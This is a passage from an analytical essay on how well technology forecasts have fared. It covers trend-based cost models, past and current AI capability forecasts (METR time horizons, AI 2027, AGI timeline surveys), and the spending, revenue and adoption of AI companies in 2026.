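That finding probably understates how optimistic the forecasts were. An error in years can be calculated only for an event that has happened, so the comparison leaves out fusion power, the Moon base and every other event still to come. Suppose 50 of 100 forecast events have happened, 25 earlier than forecast and 25 later. The errors look balanced, but if the other 50 events are already overdue, three quarters of the forecasts were too early. Mullins also could not establish outcomes for more than 300 forecasts, which may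 have differed from the rest.

In her results, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as those for exactly ten years, succeeding 36% of the time compared with 34%. But the rule gave longer forecasts more room for error, allowing a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three. The similar success rates therefore don't mean that the distant future is as easy to predict as the near future.

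### Tests of trend forecasts

In Mullins's sample, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert opinion 16%. This difference is weaker evidence for using trends than it seems, because all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer, and half of the trend forecasts came from a single United Nations document on urban and rural population, which changes slowly. A better comparison applies different methods to the same technologies.

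In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' past estimates of what several energy technologies would cost in 2019 with estimates from statistical trends. The trend-based ranges contained the actual cost more often because the experts' ranges were too narrow. Both methods underestimated progress in most of the technologies.

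Researchers have also tested trends by hindcasting, which means forecasting the later part of a historical record from the earlier part alone and comparing the forecast with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Béla Nagy and colleagues, 2013) did this for the costs of 62 technologies, many of them chemicals and electronic components. It compared several formulas, including the learning curve, in which cost falls as total output grows, and a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The learning curve gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good.

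The two did about equally well because output usually grew at a steady rate too. If total output grows as e^(gt), where t is time in years, and cost is proportional to output to the power −b, then cost is proportional to

e^(−bgt)

This is a constant percentage fall each year. If output grows by 25% a year (g = 0.22) and each doubling cuts cost by 20% (b = 0.32), cost falls by about 7% a year. The formulas give different answers when output stops growing steadily, as it did for American reactors after 1974.

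J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) asked how far such forecasts can be trusted in *How predictable is technological progress?* In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. In the simplest version, a forecaster who has m years of data and looks τ years ahead makes an error, in the logarithm of cost, with a variance of

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

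where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term is the sum of future shocks. The second comes from measuring the trend imperfectly, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a small mistake in the slope leads further and further from the true line.

The cost of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 15%. Given 30 years of data, the central forecast is that the cost in ten years will be 37% of today's, with roughly a two-thirds chance that it will be between 21% and 64%. For 20 years ahead, the central forecast is 14% and the range is 6% to 32%. A forecast of this kind made in 2010 would have centred on a fall of 63% by 2020. Way and colleagues report that the cost of solar power fell by about 80%, so the forecast fall would have been too small, but much closer than the 23% fall in the average projection.

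Farmer and Lafond made thousands of hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, and found that the errors were about as large as a fuller version of the model predicted. A reliable estimate of error is more useful than a high success rate, because a planner can prepare for a wide range of outcomes if the range is accurate. Way and colleagues tested similar methods on more than 50 technologies before applying them to the future of energy.

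These tests have a selection problem of their own. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Long cost records also exist mainly for products that sold well for decades, which leaves out technologies that never reached the market, such as human hibernation. The tests therefore show that a steady trend in an established product tends to continue, but not that a new technology will develop one.

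Forecasters can also draw wrong conclusions from a reliable trend. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, bases his forecasts on the exponential growth of computing power. By his own count, which Hines cites, 78% of them were correct and only 3% were wrong, but *Futurist predictions*, a blogger's review of well-known futurists, scored him at 7%. The reviewer blamed generous rounding up, a tendency to treat computers as a cure for everything, and the assumption that exponential progress must continue. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. Computing power grew roughly as he expected, but most people kept typing. His forecast also depended on how people would choose to use computers, and he had no trend from which to predict that.

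### Which technologies improved steadily

Computer chips, solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and DNA sequencing became cheaper for decades at measurable rates, but nuclear reactors did not, and neither did launches to orbit for most of the period after Apollo. The price of coal has risen and fallen for more than a century without a clear long-term trend.

The products that improved most are small and mass-produced. Charlie Wilson and colleagues (2020) compared energy technologies ranging from light bulbs to power stations in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization*. Technologies with smaller units tended to spread faster, and their costs fell faster with experience.

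Part of the reason is that solar capacity has doubled many more times than the number of reactors. The world has built about 600 power reactors, so the total has doubled a little more than nine times since the first. Solar power is built in much smaller units, and a gigawatt of capacity needs about 2.5 million panels of 400 watts each. World solar capacity grew from about one megawatt in the late 1970s to about a million megawatts in 2022, which is 20 doublings. Even if both technologies had become 20% cheaper with each doubling, reactor costs would have fallen by 87% and solar costs by almost 99%.

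Solar panel makers probably learned faster than reactor builders because they got results sooner. A panel maker can change a production step, measure the next thousand panels and undo the change if it fails. An engineer who improves a reactor design may wait ten years to see it running, and by then the next reactors are already under construction. Reactor builders also have good reason to avoid experiments, since a failed reactor can bankrupt its owner, while a failed batch of panels costs little. Large projects also have to fit a particular site, local rules and a temporary workforce.

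Complexity slows improvement too. James McNerney and colleagues (2011), in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement*, modelled a product as a set of parts, each of which affects the cost of some others. Engineers redesign one part at a time and keep a change only if it lowers the total cost. If a change to one part alters d parts in all, the cost falls on a learning curve with an exponent of

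b = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With γ = 1, a product in which each change affects three parts becomes 21% cheaper every time the number of attempts doubles. If each change affects ten parts, the figure is only 7%, because an improvement in one place usually causes trouble in another. In a reactor, a thicker pipe may need stronger supports, a new safety analysis and a larger building.

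Size itself is probably not the cause. The aeroplanes from which Theodore Wright derived the learning curve were large and complicated, but their makers built many of the same model. Repeating a design also helped EDF. Small products, too, fail to improve when too few are sold. The databases may also exaggerate the advantage of small units, because small products that stay expensive tend to disappear before anyone has recorded decades of prices.

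Extrapolating a trend also requires past measurements. Solar panels have a price per watt and chips a price per component, so a forecaster in 1980 could extend a line through past prices. The 1964 automation panel could have done the same for the cost of a calculation, which had been falling since the 1940s. But no computer of the time could read and answer an ordinary IQ test, so the panel had no earlier scores to extrapolate from, and its date of 1990 for machine intelligence was a guess about when someone would find a method.

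## How recent AI forecasts have fared

Unlike the automation panel of 1964, today's forecasters have plenty of test scores to work from. Researchers test each new AI model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with answers that a program or a judge can check. Forecasts made since about 2015 have erred in both directions. Experts and entrants in forecasting contests mostly underestimated progress on language, mathematics and programming, while company executives promised driverless cars by dates that proved years too early.

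### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay for secondary school. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023. By his count, the researchers were too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six. Their median date for the history essay was 2023, and he judged that AI could write one that year.

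Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly new respondents, whose forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came sooner than their median dates and none came later. Three of the nine had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey ended, reached five more that respondents had put four to ten years away.

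The score of nine to none exaggerates the bias, because Alexander checked the answers within about a year. All the median dates were 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet be late. Still, a well-informed group would not have put so many existing or imminent abilities years into the future. Alexander suspects that respondents picked whatever delay sounded reasonable. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone's expected date moved three years later. Alexander compares this with Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away.

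Forecasters with strong records also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, ran a contest for superforecasters, people who had predicted unusually well in earlier tournaments. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, they expected the best model of June 2022 to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of problems from secondary-school competitions, but it solved 50%. They expected a score of 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and the best model scored 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than they did. His forecasts for the following year were much more accurate, with both results near the middle of his ranges.

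The largest error in Grace's surveys may be the forecast for the Putnam, a very difficult American university mathematics contest. The median forecast for when AI would match the contest's top competitors was 2051 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2022 survey. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90.

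Forecasts about more than test scores have a more mixed record. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored 69 forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers. The forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and showed no bias overall.

Some experts still underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the institute questions repeatedly over three years. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the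 Future of AI Research*. Forecasts varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of a more enthusiastic group, 421 people surveyed at the start of 2025. Most of them read a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

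| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55–72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |

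On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the score of a solution by human experts. The two ranges are there because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, around the time of the survey. Respondents were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

The survey's respondents did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was out of date. But revenue also grew 4.8-fold in the year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

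Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, takes such results as a reason to trust the community that worried early about advanced AI. As a journalist in 2015, he had dismissed its concerns. His examples include Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came third and fourteenth in the survey, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of AI investment for 2026. The total now looks likely to be $650–700 billion. Matthews's evidence counts against dismissing this community, but he picked forecasters who had done well, and a few of 421 entrants will do well by luck.

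The same community also made forecasts that were far too fast. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, that year. *2025 in AI predictions* scores Musk's claim as mostly false and McLau's forecast as false.

### What a benchmark score measures

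LiveCodeBench Pro gets new problem sets over time, and GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the problems in the set for the third quarter of 2025. A better model could score lower on a harder set, so the institute says only that the final result for its question will be at least 33%.

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so even a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. The forecasters who expected 88% may have overestimated the quality of the test more than the ability of the models. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores without any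 gain in ability. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so the near-perfect forecast of a 40% score was partly luck.

Even a sound benchmark covers only work that is easy to mark. RE-Bench problems have clear goals and quick feedback, and a model can work on one at a time, whereas a researcher at an AI company has to choose the problem, work with millions of lines of existing code and coordinate with colleagues. The research organisation METR ran a randomised trial of experienced programmers working on software they knew well. They took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although those tools already did well on programming benchmarks. Tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is poor evidence about 2026, but it shows how much test scores can overstate usefulness.

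### Driverless cars and Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Forecasts of driverless cars show the same gap between a demonstration and a useful product. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, keeps a list of twenty promises about driverless cars, made mostly by company executives around 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that eighteen were due by the end of 2025 and that none of those has come true, even late.

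Brooks published his own predictions about cars, AI and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018 and scores them every year. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Overall, he thinks he was slightly too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought him a pessimist. He correctly predicted that a successor to the AI methods of the time would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as that successor, but admits he had no idea what it would be. He also expected people to have access to a conversational program with long-term memory by 2025, which he thinks was too early. On spaceflight, he did not foresee that SpaceX would go from 46 Falcon 9 launches to 582 in eight years.

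Brooks's hardest prediction to score is that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He wrote in January 2025 that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He does not count his prediction as wrong, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck and the cars do not always stop where passengers want. For someone who only wants a ride without a driver, his forecast was wrong by about eight years. His objection is stronger on cost, since paying those staff reduces the savings from removing the driver.

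In his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settles seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 ahead of time. One is that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. For this prediction, he relaxes his definition of driverless to include cars with remote help. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and plans to serve ten by the end of 2026, so it would need to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He is very probably right, but he uses the loose definition only where his forecast would still be correct under it, and otherwise uses the strict one. He does concede that he was wrong to expect tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026.

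Readers have disputed other parts of Brooks's scorecards. In a discussion of the *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one objected to a newer prediction, not on the 2018 list, because Brooks measured progress in quantum computing by the largest number a machine had factored, which will hardly change until engineers can correct errors. A larger problem is that a "no earlier than" forecast succeeds if the event never happens. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every technology would so far be right about every one that has not arrived. Brooks's scorecards are good evidence that executives promised too much, but weaker evidence that he can predict when a technology will arrive.

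### The trend in METR's time horizon

The most influential measurement in current forecasts is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR collects programming and research tasks, times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would need, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

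p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. With β = 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

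The 50% horizon was about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by other groups, including one by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, are about four months.

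The date when models reach a horizon of one working month depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings more. Models would reach that horizon in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, in May 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in early 2028 if it doubled every 196 days.

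By 2026, the best models were near the limit of what METR's test could measure. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and says its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that. It has too few long tasks, which are expensive to make because somebody has to spend days doing each one. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut delays a forecast by only about six weeks. A more important limitation is that the tasks mostly involve software and have results that are easy to check.

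Simon, Minsky and Good reasoned from a few impressive programs, so nobody in the 1960s could check whether their predictions were on schedule. Someone who now expects models to do month-long tasks in 2027 can check each new model against the trend in task length and revise the forecast date. Forecasters still need judgement to get from long programming tasks to human-level AI, and no trend shows what task length would be enough.

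A detailed model can also fail because of one bad estimate. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power was needed to train a machine with human abilities and when somebody could afford it. Her median was 2052, which she moved to 2040 two years later. In a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander found that she predicted investment and the price of computing quite well. But she assumed that better methods would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

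### AI 2027 against events

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, an AI company automates programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far better than people at everything, by the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's own was later still, so the scenario was already faster than their central forecasts.

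In a 2021 blog post, Kokotajlo predicted how AI would develop up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he got almost everything right. American limits on chip exports to China and AI victories at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than he expected, and the surge of AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

In early 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Results varied widely between measures:

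- The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- AI sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the group had overestimated the effect at the start.

Progress on the time horizon was about as fast as in a typical run of the group's forecasting model (1.04 times its pace), but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

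The headline figure also depends on how the group averaged. Seven of its fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, so it averaged within categories first. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The group's method gave a less flattering result than either, and choosing it makes the self-assessment more credible. The group was more lenient with vague predictions. It counted the claim that companies would update models "frequently" as a success, and a reader objected that the group had never defined the word.

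At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 become 51 months, which moves superintelligence to mid-2029. The group's own estimate was mid-2030, because it allowed for slower growth in computing power. By July 2026 it put the pace closer to 75%, which would mean the end of 2028 without that allowance. Someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue has since moved further ahead of the predictions and that valuation has roughly caught up.

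### The forecasts now standing

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The later update made these dates slightly earlier. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) describes the milestone as full automation of software engineering, but an AI could meet the definition while the company still found its programmers useful.

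In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their median without that assumption would be later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2047 as the superforecasters' median year on the same assumption.

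Metaculus has two popular questions. The easier one requires a single system to pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass for human in conversation. The harder one requires a system to show expert knowledge and programming skill, pass a tougher conversation test and assemble a physical model. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024).

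| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Easier "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder "general" AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
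| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

Metaculus dates have moved a great deal. Alexander reports that the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose by about 15 years and then dropped again in the spring of 2022. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks named individuals and finds that nearly all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. These swings suggest that recent news strongly influences the dates.

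The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of forecasters. The last two rows of the table come from the same survey, which asked about tasks in one question and occupations in another. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the answers are 69 years apart, about three times the gap between Kokotajlo and the institute's experts. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with medians of 2061 and 2138. A settled view should not shift by decades because a question mentions occupations instead of tasks, so neither date deserves much confidence.

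But definitions do not explain all the disagreement. In early 2026 Lifland expected about two years between full automation of coding and superintelligence, which would easily count as AGI under the institute's definition. Adding two years to his median gives 2032, 18 years before the experts' date. Some of that gap reflects disagreement about what benchmarks show. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades because he thinks benchmark gains are weaker evidence of progress towards it. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which reports a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, also describes serious disagreement about what would follow if AI could automate AI research.

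The institute's experts also expect the measured trend to slow. When they answered, the best model's 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, and their median date for a model reaching eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated for the 80% horizon, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. That would test the disagreement unusually early, but METR may not be able to measure a horizon that long. With β = 1, the formula above converts an 80% horizon of eight hours to a 50% horizon of 32 hours, twice the length that METR's present tasks can measure reliably.

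## Whether the earlier causes are present in AI now

Reactor orders collapsed mainly because of weak demand and high costs, and the US government cut Apollo's budget because it had won the race to the Moon. The AI forecasts of the 1960s failed because the programs stopped improving. Anyone who expects a similar reversal in AI now should be able to find at least one of these conditions in the field today.

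Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, but mostly to draw lessons for policy rather than to make forecasts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this. Critics of such work object that AI has uses across the whole economy, that private companies develop it and that it is hard to detect. Hatz answers that most of the lessons don't depend on close similarity. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, examples of policies that failed, and a reason to take ambitious proposals seriously. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful too. This is a good defence of borrowing policy ideas, but it does not help a forecaster. A prediction that AI will lose its funding because nuclear power did is reliable only to the extent that the same causes are present in AI.

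### Technical limits

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it can track progress after models have mastered the older tests. It assumes that a model of capability C scores about

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model gets half marks when C equals D. The best model scored 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). That is about 16 points a year, slightly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch measured from September 2024. A point has no fixed value in useful work, but the index shows no sign of a stall.

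Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still expects one. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks a machine must learn how the physical world responds to actions, which text mostly leaves out. He has also argued that errors pile up because a language model writes one piece of a word at a time. If each piece has a probability e of a mistake that the model cannot undo, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability

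(1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error in each piece, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 pieces is right about once in 22,000 attempts. Like the combinatorial explosion, this would be a problem that faster computers could do little to solve.

LeCun's argument for a barrier assumes that a model cannot undo its mistakes. Current models test the programs they write and go back when something fails. METR's 50% time horizon grew more than 270-fold in three years. If models could not correct their mistakes, their error rate would have had to fall by roughly the same factor to produce that growth. The argument may still apply to work where mistakes stay hidden, which METR's tasks mostly leave out.

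Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks fail on problems unlike their training examples and need symbolic reasoning as well. He wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark comes close to testing his claim because it puts the player into unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. Marcus could fairly reply that the extra software is conventional programming, but even the standard score is far above what his view would have led most people to expect. He disputes that the model is AGI.

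Open-ended research gives the sceptics better evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The model did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and a newer model might do better.

The main cause of the early AI disappointments is not visible today. It was not visible in 1960 either, but researchers then had no series of measurements that could have shown a slowdown.

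### What companies spend and earn

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, mostly for AI, up from about $410 billion in 2025. By the end of October, their plans totaled $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. The companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). To meet the definition of a reversal, annual spending would have to fall to about $360 billion, less than they spent in 2025.

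The large technology companies can no longer pay for all their AI investment from profits. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $24.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $9.1 billion a year later. Amazon's and Meta's were also negative. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta planned to raise $95 billion the same way. The European Central Bank counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on the technology companies' balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

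Anthropic's revenue is better documented than OpenAI's, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter and $16.9 billion for the third. Revenue therefore grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, and by 46% from the second to the third.

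The company also made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its half-year net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting effect. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

OpenAI publishes no such accounts. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion. Reports in mid-August had put it at just over $40 billion. A rise of about 70% in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

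Anthropic has committed to buy far more computing power than its current revenue can pay for. Estimates of its commitments range from $637 billion (Kahawatungu's total for the contracts named in the filing) to nearly $900 billion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). If it spreads $800 billion evenly over seven years, it will need $114 billion a year for computing alone, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion.

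AI companies are committing money in expectation of growth, as American utilities did when they ordered reactors for growth that then slowed, but the AI companies' bet is bolder. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing by 46% a quarter, it will multiply by 4.5 in a year, compared with only 1.7 at 15% a quarter. Anthropic could afford its spending commitments at the faster rate but would have difficulty meeting them at the slower one, even though customers would be buying more AI in both cases.

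Sellers of AI chips and computing power also help to create demand for them, as reactor makers did with their turnkey contracts. Croucher (2026) writes in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in its customers and backed their loans. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all sell chips or computing power for AI, bought Anthropic shares in a private sale worth $26 billion. The ECB warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

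### Slow adoption

Even if demand is real, it may grow more slowly than the builders expect. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for this. By "normal" they mean comparable to other major technologies, such as electricity or the internet. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Factory owners needed about four decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

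In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied that many doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. They also argued that AI could speed up AI research without first spreading through the economy, because a few companies that already employ the relevant experts could automate that work themselves. The resulting systems might then quickly change everything else.

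The two groups later found that they disagreed less than the titles of their work suggest. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out their shared view that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a much more general system, which would not be normal. They still disagree, mostly about when that will happen, which is a question about capability.

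Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of American firms would use it in a little under five years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan summarised in September, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

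Those who do use AI are spending much more on it. By September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold, according to Kahawatungu's account of the company's IPO filing. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. That is a small sum for such large companies, so it is evidence of wide experimentation more than of dependence.

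The expert systems of the 1980s failed at this stage, but current models don't need specialists to maintain a set of rules, and ordinary staff can instruct them in plain English. The flat profit figure suggests that many companies still haven't found a valuable use for AI, which was also true of most companies that bought expert systems.

### Falling prices and rising bills

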